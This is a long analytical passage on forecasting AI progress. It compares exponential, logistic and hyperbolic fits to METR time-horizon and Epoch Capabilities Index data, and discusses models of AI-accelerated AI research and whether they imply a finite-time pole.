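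That curve fits the earlier models badly. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, while METR measured 5.4 minutes. In its early years it doubles about every three months, more than twice as fast as the horizon grew between 2019 and 2024. On a logarithmic scale these errors would count heavily, and the data show much less sign of a bend. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point more broadly, arguing that METR's steep curve and the almost straight line of Epoch AI's capability index are essentially the same picture.

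### Why the errors are not comparable

Ge and colleagues report each curve's mean squared error on the raw horizons. The last column gives the square root of that figure, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | error in the raw horizons | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model, logistic curves | probability of the task results | 204 | 14 |
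| METR's exponential | error in the logarithms of the horizons | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model, splines | probability of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

(A spline is a flexible curve made of joined polynomials.)

Ge and colleagues call this comparison unfair. The single logistic was fitted to minimise the same error the table reports, while the other curves were fitted to different targets. All the scores are also in-sample. METR's exponential has two parameters, the single logistic has three, and the two-part model with logistic curves has six.

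A fairer comparison also fits the exponential to the raw horizons. For the same eight models, its squared error is then about twice that of the logistic curve, compared with twelve times in the table. The logistic curve still fits better, but one more data point could easily reverse the ranking.

The last row shows that the table can mislead. A two-part exponential model includes METR's simple exponential as a limiting case, since the reasoning part can shrink to nothing. It could not fit worse if both models were fitted to the same objective. Its error is more than eight times as large because it was fitted to a different one. A single miss of 200 minutes would account for most of that error, so the figure of 2,875 is little evidence against exponential growth.

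### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The two-part model is the more interesting proposal because it gives a reason for the bend:

h = γ₁b(d)(1 + γ₂r(d))

The base curve b covers everything except reasoning, including model size, training data and ordinary post-training. The reasoning curve r covers training a model to work through a problem in steps. Both are logistic functions of the release date d. The bracket equals 1 for models without reasoning and rises towards 1 + γ₂ for reasoning models, so a fully developed reasoning method multiplies the horizon by that factor.

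Ge and colleagues estimated the parameters directly from the models' successes and failures on METR's tasks. They put the midpoint of the base curve at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. On this account, developers improved the base models by scaling them up until the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then sustained overall growth. A steady exponential trend would therefore be the result of two successive technologies, and extending it would mean predicting a third.

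Other evidence supports part of this account. The training compute of most leading models grew much more slowly after GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes a recent acceleration to reasoning models. Moss likewise thought a straight line with a break around o1 looked better on METR's original graphs than an unbroken one.

The dates of the two midpoints have much less support. After October 2024, almost every model in the data is a reasoning model, so the base curve appears only multiplied by the reasoning curve. A lower base curve with a higher reasoning curve could give nearly the same horizons. The reasoning curve's midpoint is also more than six months after the last data point, so its ceiling is very uncertain.

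The number of components is also a choice. Ge and colleagues say they could split the two components further, into data, training methods and network architecture, if developers disclosed enough about them. They call the assumption that the components multiply plausible, but say it needs much more validation.

### What the theorem shows

To support the model, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler product of k logistic curves:

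f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, and each technology reaches its midpoint α units after the one before it, with α at least 2. Well before its midpoint, a factor σ(x − iα) is close to e^(x − iα). Well after it, the factor is close to 1. The proof uses these approximations for the unfinished and finished technologies, and bounds the errors they introduce. It finds three phases:

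| Phase | f(x), roughly | Growth rate of f, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Before x = 0 | proportional to e^(kx) | k |
| From 0 to kα | e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²) | k − x/α |
| After kα | between 1/4 and 1 | falls to zero |

The growth rate is the slope of ln f. In the middle phase, ln f is −(α/2)(k − x/α)², so the growth rate is k − x/α. It falls linearly from k to zero over the phase.

Ge and colleagues describe this phase as exponential progress that continues until the last midpoint, and elsewhere as "squared exponential" growth. Both descriptions are misleading, because the minus sign produces the rising half of a bell curve. They are more accurate in their next sentence, where they note that the base of the exponential shrinks as individual technologies level off.

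Suppose four technologies each double ability once a year early in their lives, and their gains multiply. Together they double ability every three months at first. The doubling time rises to four months once the first technology has levelled off, six months after the second, and a year after the third. Growth stops after the fourth. In practice the doubling time lengthens gradually. The combined percentage growth rate can never rise, because the percentage growth rate of every logistic curve falls from the start.

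A sum of logistic curves whose ceilings rise by equal ratios at regular intervals grows exponentially on average until the last wave. In the theorem's product, by contrast, the growth rate falls once the first technology matures.

The theorem also differs from the fitted model in that its factors start near zero and grow exponentially from the outset, so a technology adds to growth long before anyone has invented it. The fitted model's reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂r, has almost no effect until reasoning takes off, then raises the horizon by a fixed ratio and levels off. A series of such factors, equally large and evenly spaced, would produce the exponential envelope that earlier sections derived for steps of constant ratio. Growth can also accelerate when a new factor takes off, which the theorem's product does not allow.

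The theorem therefore doesn't show that technologies that multiply one another must produce a steady slowdown. The fitted model levels off because it contains only two such technologies. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave that judgment to people who know the field.

### The single curve against later models

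Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data. METR measured its horizon on both task suites, so it gives the cleanest comparison. The forecasts below come from the curve with a ceiling of 210 minutes.

| AI model | Forecast | METR, old suite | METR, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | | about 12 hours |
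| Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 | 3.2 hours | | at least 16 hours |

Opus 4.5's horizon on the old suite was already above the ceiling. That result alone is not decisive, because its 95% range ran from under two hours to 21 hours. But adding this one horizon to the eight and refitting all three parameters is enough to remove the ceiling. The error keeps falling as the ceiling rises, so the best logistic curve becomes an exponential with a doubling time of about 140 days. METR decided against fitting a logistic curve because of this instability.

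METR added the new measurement, for Opus 4.5, to its chart on 19 December 2025, before the preprint, which is dated 9 February 2026.

The change of task suite matters for the two later models because the new suite raised the horizons of recent models by up to 55%. Even if the ceiling were raised by 55%, to about 5.4 hours, Opus 4.6's horizon would still be more than twice as long.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is itself uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how far other reasonable methods would move it:

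- Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.
- Replacing the assumed relation between task length and success lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which would leave Opus 4.6 at nearly 8 hours.
- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

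Opus 4.6's horizon would have to be reduced by about 60% to fall below the adjusted ceiling of 5.4 hours, and it would still be above the original ceiling of 3.5 hours. Several corrections together could bring it lower, but they would not explain Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours, so the single logistic curve failed within months.

An error in the human times that affects all tasks equally would also leave the later models above the ceiling, because it would move their horizons and the ceiling by the same factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

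### The two-part model since July 2026

The product of base ability and reasoning is harder to test, because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Before that date, a model on METR's trend is not evidence for one curve over the other.

Measured horizons in early 2026 were longer than both the exponential and the two-part model predicted. An exponential that starts from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours on the new suite and doubles every 196 days, METR's long-run pace, gives about 7 hours in early February and 8 in mid-March, far below the measurements. The two-part model's forecast was therefore too low even before its predicted plateau. A higher ceiling for reasoning or a later midpoint could correct this, but either would also delay the plateau.

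METR's November update is the first useful evidence from after that date. Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement, and Newsroom America describes a continued exponential trend on checkable tasks, neither of which fits a plateau that has already begun.

However, the test has not been running for long. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, a complete stop in early July would have left it at a little under half the exponential's level by the update. The uncertainty in a single model's horizon is often about as large as that gap. If the reasoning curve had only just passed its midpoint, the horizon would still be rising and the gap would be even smaller.

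The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks timed by few people or none. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

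METR's study of Anthropic also counts against an early plateau. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. This measure differs from the time horizon and covers only one developer, but a slowdown across AI as a whole should have been visible there too.

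The best evidence for a bend is the slower growth that Naam found between June and October on OpenAI's real research tasks, which are hard to check automatically. He also uses data from Google, but little or none from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Four months of slower growth do not establish a ceiling, but they fit the idea that reasoning methods help less on such work because reinforcement learning needs a clear measure of success. A researcher choosing a new direction, for example, may not know for months whether the choice was good.

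Growth might also slow to a lower exponential rate without levelling off, as the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts. The two-part model cannot represent this outcome, because its base curve levels off too. Horizons measured through 2027 would distinguish the two possibilities much better than a few more months of data.

### How strong a claim the data support

Most of the preprint makes a modest claim. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, write that no data can rule out either alternative, and present their model as a competing hypothesis. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and the near-tie between Moss's exponential, accelerating and saturating trends supports them on this.

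They also make a stronger claim, that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. This doesn't follow from the weaker claim, because if the data can't distinguish an exponential from a logistic curve, they support both about equally.

*Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the stronger claim in its title. Its abstract repeats that the midpoint has already passed, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate forecasts and for better academic discussion. The abstract contains no mention of a change to the fit or a reply to the criticism of the preprint. By the time of the conference in July, METR had published horizons several times longer than the single curve's ceiling.

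### How long should a trend last?

The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known criticism of the forecast in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. The air speed record, for example, rose through three or four generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to develop another. But he objects to assuming that a trend will bend just when someone happens to analyse it.

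He gives three cases of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off in countries where they kept falling. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual energy forecast, repeatedly projected that the growth of solar power would flatten. The third case is the Wharton forecast, which he illustrates with a chart of the next AI model released.

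These cases show a real risk of predicting a slowdown too early, but he chose them because the predictions failed, so they don't show how often such predictions are wrong. Someone who predicted in 1960 that population growth would soon slow would have been right.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that an observer probably doesn't arrive near the very end. If the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life, and the trend has lasted a years so far, then

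chance that it ends within s years = s/(a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so a, the trend's age, was seven years when he wrote. The formula then gives a 2/9 (22%) chance that the trend would end within two years, and a median forecast of seven more years. The average forecast is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long.

The forecast from Lindy's law depends heavily on the starting date, and Alexander calls 2019 somewhat arbitrary. The chance of the trend ending within two years is about 13% if we count from the breakthrough of deep learning in 2012, and about 55% if we count from the first reasoning model in September 2024. The two-part model implies that the later date is the relevant one, since reasoning has driven most of the recent growth. Lindy's law can't be used to choose between the dates, because the starting date is one of its inputs.

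Alexander also questions what the formula's probability distribution means for AI. People don't look at trends at random moments, and they may pay most attention when a trend is steepest. The rule also doesn't predict what comes next, since a trend can end by speeding up or slowing down.

World population shows how badly the rule can fail. In 1960, the hyperbola described nearly two thousand years of data, so the formula would have given a chance of about half a per cent that the pattern would end within ten years, but the growth rate peaked within a few years. Birth and death rates gave demographers better grounds for a forecast than the age of the trend. For AI, Alexander likewise prefers explicit models of data centres, costs and research progress to the rule, where forecasters have them.

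## Capability indices tested on later models

The time horizon comes from one organisation's set of tasks, so a change in its growth may reflect the tasks as much as the AI models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI compared growth curves on four measures of ability and scored each curve on models released later than those used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, described those three best.

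### An index with no maximum

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the broadest of the four measures, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. It works like the item response models described earlier, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope, and a model's expected result on it is a logistic function of the model's ECI. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

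Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an index because, it says, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. This saturation is weak evidence in the dispute over growth curves, because percentage scores follow an S-curve even when ability improves steadily. Steady progress therefore produces a series of saturating benchmarks even if none of the underlying technologies is levelling off.

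*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, found that estimated ability rose roughly in a straight line over time, although the calculation uses no release dates or data on computing power. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the ECI, unlike METR's time horizon, isn't tied to a quantity that people can interpret outside the tests. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line in the ECI is similar to exponential growth in the horizon.

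### Four measures and eight curves

The other three measures were:

- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from four sources, including the research-level benchmark FrontierMath and a mock competition exam
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks

The measures overlap, because FrontierMath, the mock exam and WeirdML also count towards the ECI. So agreement between the ECI and the mathematics index is weaker confirmation than either index's agreement with METR's horizon.

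Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first data point. Epoch AI fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so the last column shows how the horizon itself grows under each curve.

| Curve | Equation | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | exponential |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | two exponentials |
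| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break | exponential, with at most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 | superexponential, no pole |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | superexponential, no pole |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | superexponential, no pole |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct), c > 0 | double exponential, no pole |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | superexponential, pole at t₀ |

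Epoch AI used BIC to decide whether the piecewise line had a break. The smooth curves were included to represent acceleration, and none could level off. Only the two models made of separate lines allowed growth to slow, and they had no ceiling either. Epoch AI did not test a logistic or multi-logistic curve.

### How the contest worked

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The default version includes only models that beat every earlier one, and a second version includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two contain a value for every day. One repeats the best score to date until a new model beats it, and the other connects successive records with straight lines, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

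The test used expanding-window cross-validation, which fits each curve to the data up to a cutoff, compares its forecasts with later data, and repeats this with later cutoffs. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance and also calculated errors for the next data point alone and for windows of three, nine and twelve months.

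Epoch AI then checked how easily the ranking could change. For the versions with one point per model, it dropped each observation in turn and ranked the curves again. For the daily versions, it dropped successive blocks of 10% of the data. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it ranked above the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, so with 20 observations, once was enough. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

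### Two lines and a jump

The reasoning split performed best across the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The results are good evidence against a single straight line, but much weaker evidence about which curve should replace it.

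In September 2026, Epoch AI used newer ECI data to fit one line to the best reasoning models and another to the best other models. The reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the others had gained 6 points a year up to early 2025. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, the reasoning-model line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

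The two-line model benefits from hindsight. There were no reasoning models at the ECI's first cutoff, in June 2024, so nobody could have fitted the second line or known it would be needed. The model's good forecasts came after the change, when both groups existed, so they show that the new pace lasted but not that anyone could have predicted it.

The cause of the faster pace is also less clear than the model's name implies. Epoch AI says the division between reasoning and other models isn't clear-cut, because developers began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning at around the same time. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, placed the ECI's change of pace in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, but warns that scores from before 2023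 are very uncertain.

In the September 2026 data, growth also sped up among models without reasoning. Their best score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. GPT-4's score has a 90% range of 121 to 130, so its true score may be lower and the first year's gain larger. Even so, reasoning may have been only part of what changed in 2024.

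WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the benchmark's conditions are unusual, since models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

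The benchmark's creator reached a similar result by converting the scores into time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the horizon doubled about every five months. By these estimates, it doubled about every four months before o1-preview and every six and a half months after it. The early horizons are too uncertain to establish a slowdown (GPT-4's 95% range is 4 to 51 minutes), but they don't support an acceleration either.

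Progress sped up on three measures but not on the fourth, which is evidence against a law of growth that applies to AI ability as a whole. A new training method that helps more on some tasks than on others would explain the difference more easily. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have seen the same gain.

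### Where the hyperbola stands

In its text, Epoch AI reports no separate rank or error for the hyperbola on any of the four measures. A rough fit to the ECI scores published in September 2026 gives some idea of how it compares. The fit uses the 18 models, from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, that had the highest score of any model when they were released. It also includes a logistic curve above a fixed starting level.

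| Curve | Free parameters | Squared error | AICc gap | Forecast for 3 September 2026 | Forecast for 12 November 2026 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning split | 4 | 19 | 0 | 165 | 168 | 14 points a year |
| Logistic with starting level | 4 | about 60 | 21 | 163 | 164 | ceiling of about 167 |
| Hyperbola | 3 | about 106 | 27 | 169 | 174 | pole around 2031 |
| Single line | 2 | 167 | 32 | 164 | 167 | 14 points a year |

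The hyperbola fits better than a single line but far worse than the two-line model, mainly because no smooth curve can follow the jump in autumn 2024, when o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the previous best model, released less than three months earlier. Counting the date of the split as a fifth parameter would add about 4.6 to the two-line model's AICc, but it would still be well ahead of the hyperbola. The margin is probably overstated, because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so their errors are correlated.

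The logistic curve fits the in-sample data better than the hyperbola, so leaving S-curves out of the comparison may have affected the ranking below first place. The logistic curve's ceiling is no more reliable than the early ceilings discussed in previous sections, and it was soon tested against new models.

The contest's hyperbola is also much steeper than the classic one because it describes the logarithm of the time horizon. The horizon itself therefore eventually outgrows C/(T − t)^q for any q.

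On a logarithmic scale, the classic hyperbola has the equation

y = a − q ln(T − t)

which was not among the eight curves. The difference has a large effect on the date of the pole. The rate of steepening is 2/(T − t) for the contest's hyperbola, as it was for Pedersen's, and 1/(T − t) for this one. To match the same upward bend in the middle of the data, the classic curve needs a pole only about half as far away. With a pole in mid-2028, it fits the 18 ECI scores almost as well as the hyperbola with a pole around 2031, with a squared error of 110 compared with 106. The same scores can therefore yield dates three years apart, depending on whether the analyst treats the ECI as a logarithm. Both hyperbolas are far behind the two lines.

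### The frontier since June 2026

Epoch AI's September trend uses record-setting models up to Claude Fable 5, so later records test it. Each forecast and range below is for a model that sets a new record on the given date.

| Date | Best score | Straight-line forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2026 | 162.5 | 165.0 | 161.7–170.5 |
| 3 September 2026 | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
| Mid-November 2026 | 174 | 168.0 | 164.5–174.1 |

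In the September data, no model released after June beat Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, came within 1.5 points of it. By late August the frontier had been flat for eleven weeks, which could have been read as the top of an S-curve. OpenAI then began to release GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167, slightly above the line and already at the ceiling of the rough logistic fit.

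The November figure comes from Globaia, whose dashboard uses Epoch AI's data. It is close to the top of the straight line's range and matches the forecast of the rough hyperbola, which had been about 2 points too high for GPT-6 Astra. The figure is probably not the result of one odd model, since *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have the same ECI. A high value is also less surprising than it looks, because the range describes a single new record and the figure is for the best of several models released between September and November.

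The earlier scores give little support for a steady acceleration among reasoning models. The frontier rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But moving the dividing point two months later, to GPT-5 Pro, changes the two rates to 12.8 and 18.2, because that model was 2 points below the trend. A quadratic fitted to all 13 reasoning records is less sensitive to that choice. It bends slightly upwards and cuts the squared error by a tenth, too little to justify another parameter.

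The ECI frontier followed a straight line for two years after the jump of September 2024. It may have steepened in the autumn of 2026, and it has not bent downwards. METR's study of Anthropic found faster growth from October 2025 on the company's version of the index. This is consistent with a steepening, but METR's figure also includes newer, unreleased models. One more high score would not show that growth is hyperbolic, because a second jump followed by another straight line could also produce it.

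### Saturated benchmarks and shifting scores

Index scores are least certain at the frontier, where the rival curves differ most. Claude Fable 5's score has a 90% range of 6.4 points, twice as wide as that of OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. Some of the extra width is because Claude Fable 5 is further than o3 from GPT-5, one of the two models that fix the scale. The range is probably also wider because few benchmarks are still difficult for the best models.

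FrontierMath shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 solved less than 10% of the benchmark's hardest problems. By June, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of them, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Near 100%, a tiny difference in score means a large difference in estimated ability. Going from 97% to 99% triples the odds of a correct answer, but on a 50-problem test it means solving just one more problem.

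Benchmarks can distort the trend in either direction. If 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores 95%, so the index can plateau for reasons unrelated to ability. Epoch AI corrected for such limits when it built its WeirdML index. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the models' scores too high.

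New benchmarks can also affect the trend. People usually design them to be hard but not impossible for current models, so the collection changes along with the models it measures. The same is true of METR's suite. The acceleration that both the ECI and the time horizon showed in 2024 could therefore come partly from how people build tests, and their agreement doesn't rule that out.

Old scores change as well, because Epoch AI re-estimates all models and benchmarks together each time it adds data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 153.99 points in an earlier edition and 153.06 in the September 2026 one. The scale fixes two models at 130 and 150, so a change in the estimated underlying gap between them affects every other score. If that gap shrank by a tenth, every other distance on the scale would grow by about 11%. The trend would go from 14 points a year to nearly 16, and a model at 167 would move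 to about 169, even though no model's abilities had changed.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds its own capability scale to measure the price of AI services. It first fits ten benchmarks that link older and recent models, then holds them fixed while adding the others, so a new benchmark with few results can't distort that part of the scale. The fixed part can become outdated as models saturate those ten benchmarks, but older scores stay comparable.

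An analyst can look for a bend in the ECI only within a single edition, because a change of scale there stretches the whole record equally and doesn't change its shape. The forecast of 168 for mid-November comes from the September edition and the score of 174 from a later one, so re-estimation could account for part of the 6-point gap. Refitting the two lines to an edition that contains all the models would show how much of the gap is a real change of pace.

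## Does AI speed up AI research enough for a hyperbola?

Fitting curves to the existing data rarely shows which growth model is better, so the process that drives AI progress may be a better guide. AI systems increasingly help to program and test their successors. If every gain in ability speeds up the research that produces the next gain, progress can accelerate on its own. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, and later ones take more work. Modeled ability follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, only if the speedup from AI outweighs this rising difficulty.

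### The condition for a pole

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the two effects with a toy model in which AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes two papers, and the outcome depends on how fast that number rises:

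| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, case 1 | Months, case 1 | Papers needed, case 2 | Months, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 6.75 | 0.8 | 54 | 6.75 |

In case 1, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but twice as many researchers are writing them, so it takes three quarters as long. The doubling times add up to 2/(1 − 3/4) = 8 months, which is when the pole occurs. In case 2, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so it takes 1.5 times as long, and there is no pole. If each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

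The general condition uses a single number r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If I is that total effort and y is the level of the software, then in suitable units y = I^r. When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, effort accumulates in proportion to y, so dI/dt = cy for some constant c. Combining the two gives

dy/dt = rcy^(2 − 1/r)

This growth law has a pole if its power is above 1, which happens when r > 1. The solution is then a hyperbola with exponent q = r/(r − 1). In case 1, r is about 1.7 and q is about 2.4. Case 2 has no pole, because its r is only about 0.6. An r of 1.1 also produces a pole, but q would be 11, so the curve would look exponential for most of its length.

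Growth can be fast even without a pole. Forethought considers a case where AI takes over the research and the first doubling of software then takes one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. With r = 3, the first four doublings take 30, 19, 12 and 8 days, and growth reaches the pole in less than three months.

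### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Forethought gathers estimates from several fields, all but the last of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
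| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Computer vision is the closest of these fields to the methods behind today's leading models. Its 90% range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there the data do not show that r is above 1. The last estimate, which is the crudest, divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

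Forethought argues that these figures leave out improvements such as better prompting and entirely new abilities, and its best guess is 1 to 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing, because some of the past progress credited to researchers may have depended on faster computers. At 0.5 each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes about 30% less time, so the estimates don't determine whether the model has a pole.

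Precise equations can also hide how little is known about their inputs. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objects that half the inputs to one of its main estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees. The commenter worries that readers will mistake a formal presentation for evidence.

### The time each cycle takes

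A growth law such as dy/dt = y² assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. But an AI model can help only after its developers have built it, which may take months. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one cycle of AI improving AI research takes.

If y starts at 2 and grows continuously at a rate of y², it reaches its pole after half a unit of time. If the system can improve itself only once per unit of time, adding y² each time, its successive levels are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but every level is finite. A pole is possible only if the time between improvements shrinks towards zero.

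Doubling times shrink towards zero in this example even though the generation time never changes, so they can't be used in place of generation time. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning.

Forethought accepts that training time is an obstacle but thinks developers could shorten it. If better algorithms made training 30 times more efficient, a developer could use part of the gain to finish training three times sooner and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Repeating this would make each training run shorter than the one before. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time could be brought arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work, but such rewrites alone would soon stop helping.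 Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades.

Adding a minimum generation time to case 1 turns the hyperbola into an exponential about three quarters of the way to its pole. Suppose each doubling is one trip round the loop and no trip can take less than half a month. The first five doublings follow the hyperbola exactly and take 6.1 months. After that, software doubles every half month. It reaches 256 times its starting level at the end of month eight, where the pole would have been, and about 65,000 times by the end of the year.

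Ord considers a longer version of this sequence plausible. In it, progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the generation time. Once that time stops falling, growth is exponential again but much faster, and it levels off as a logistic curve when ability nears some ceiling. A curve fitted to data from the second phase could give good evidence for a hyperbola, even though the whole process is S-shaped and has no pole.

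An AI system could reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself. Forethought expects a good deal of room for improvement beyond the first systems able to automate AI research. Training those systems will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, so it should be possible to make learning much more efficient.

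Even accurate measurements of the feedback would not establish a pole, because a pole depends on how the feedback behaves at every higher level of y, and measurements cover only the levels reached so far. A double exponential, for example, has no pole, even though a 1% rise in y always raises the speed of growth by more than 1%. Ord therefore treats strong feedback as limited evidence for a pole and weak feedback as limited evidence against one.

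### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask a question that current data can come closer to answering. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. This happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

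return to research × research effort gained per unit of ability × ability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. As before, r is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure ability with the ECI. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. With r = 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice the research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 more ECI points double research effort, or raise it about 15% per point.

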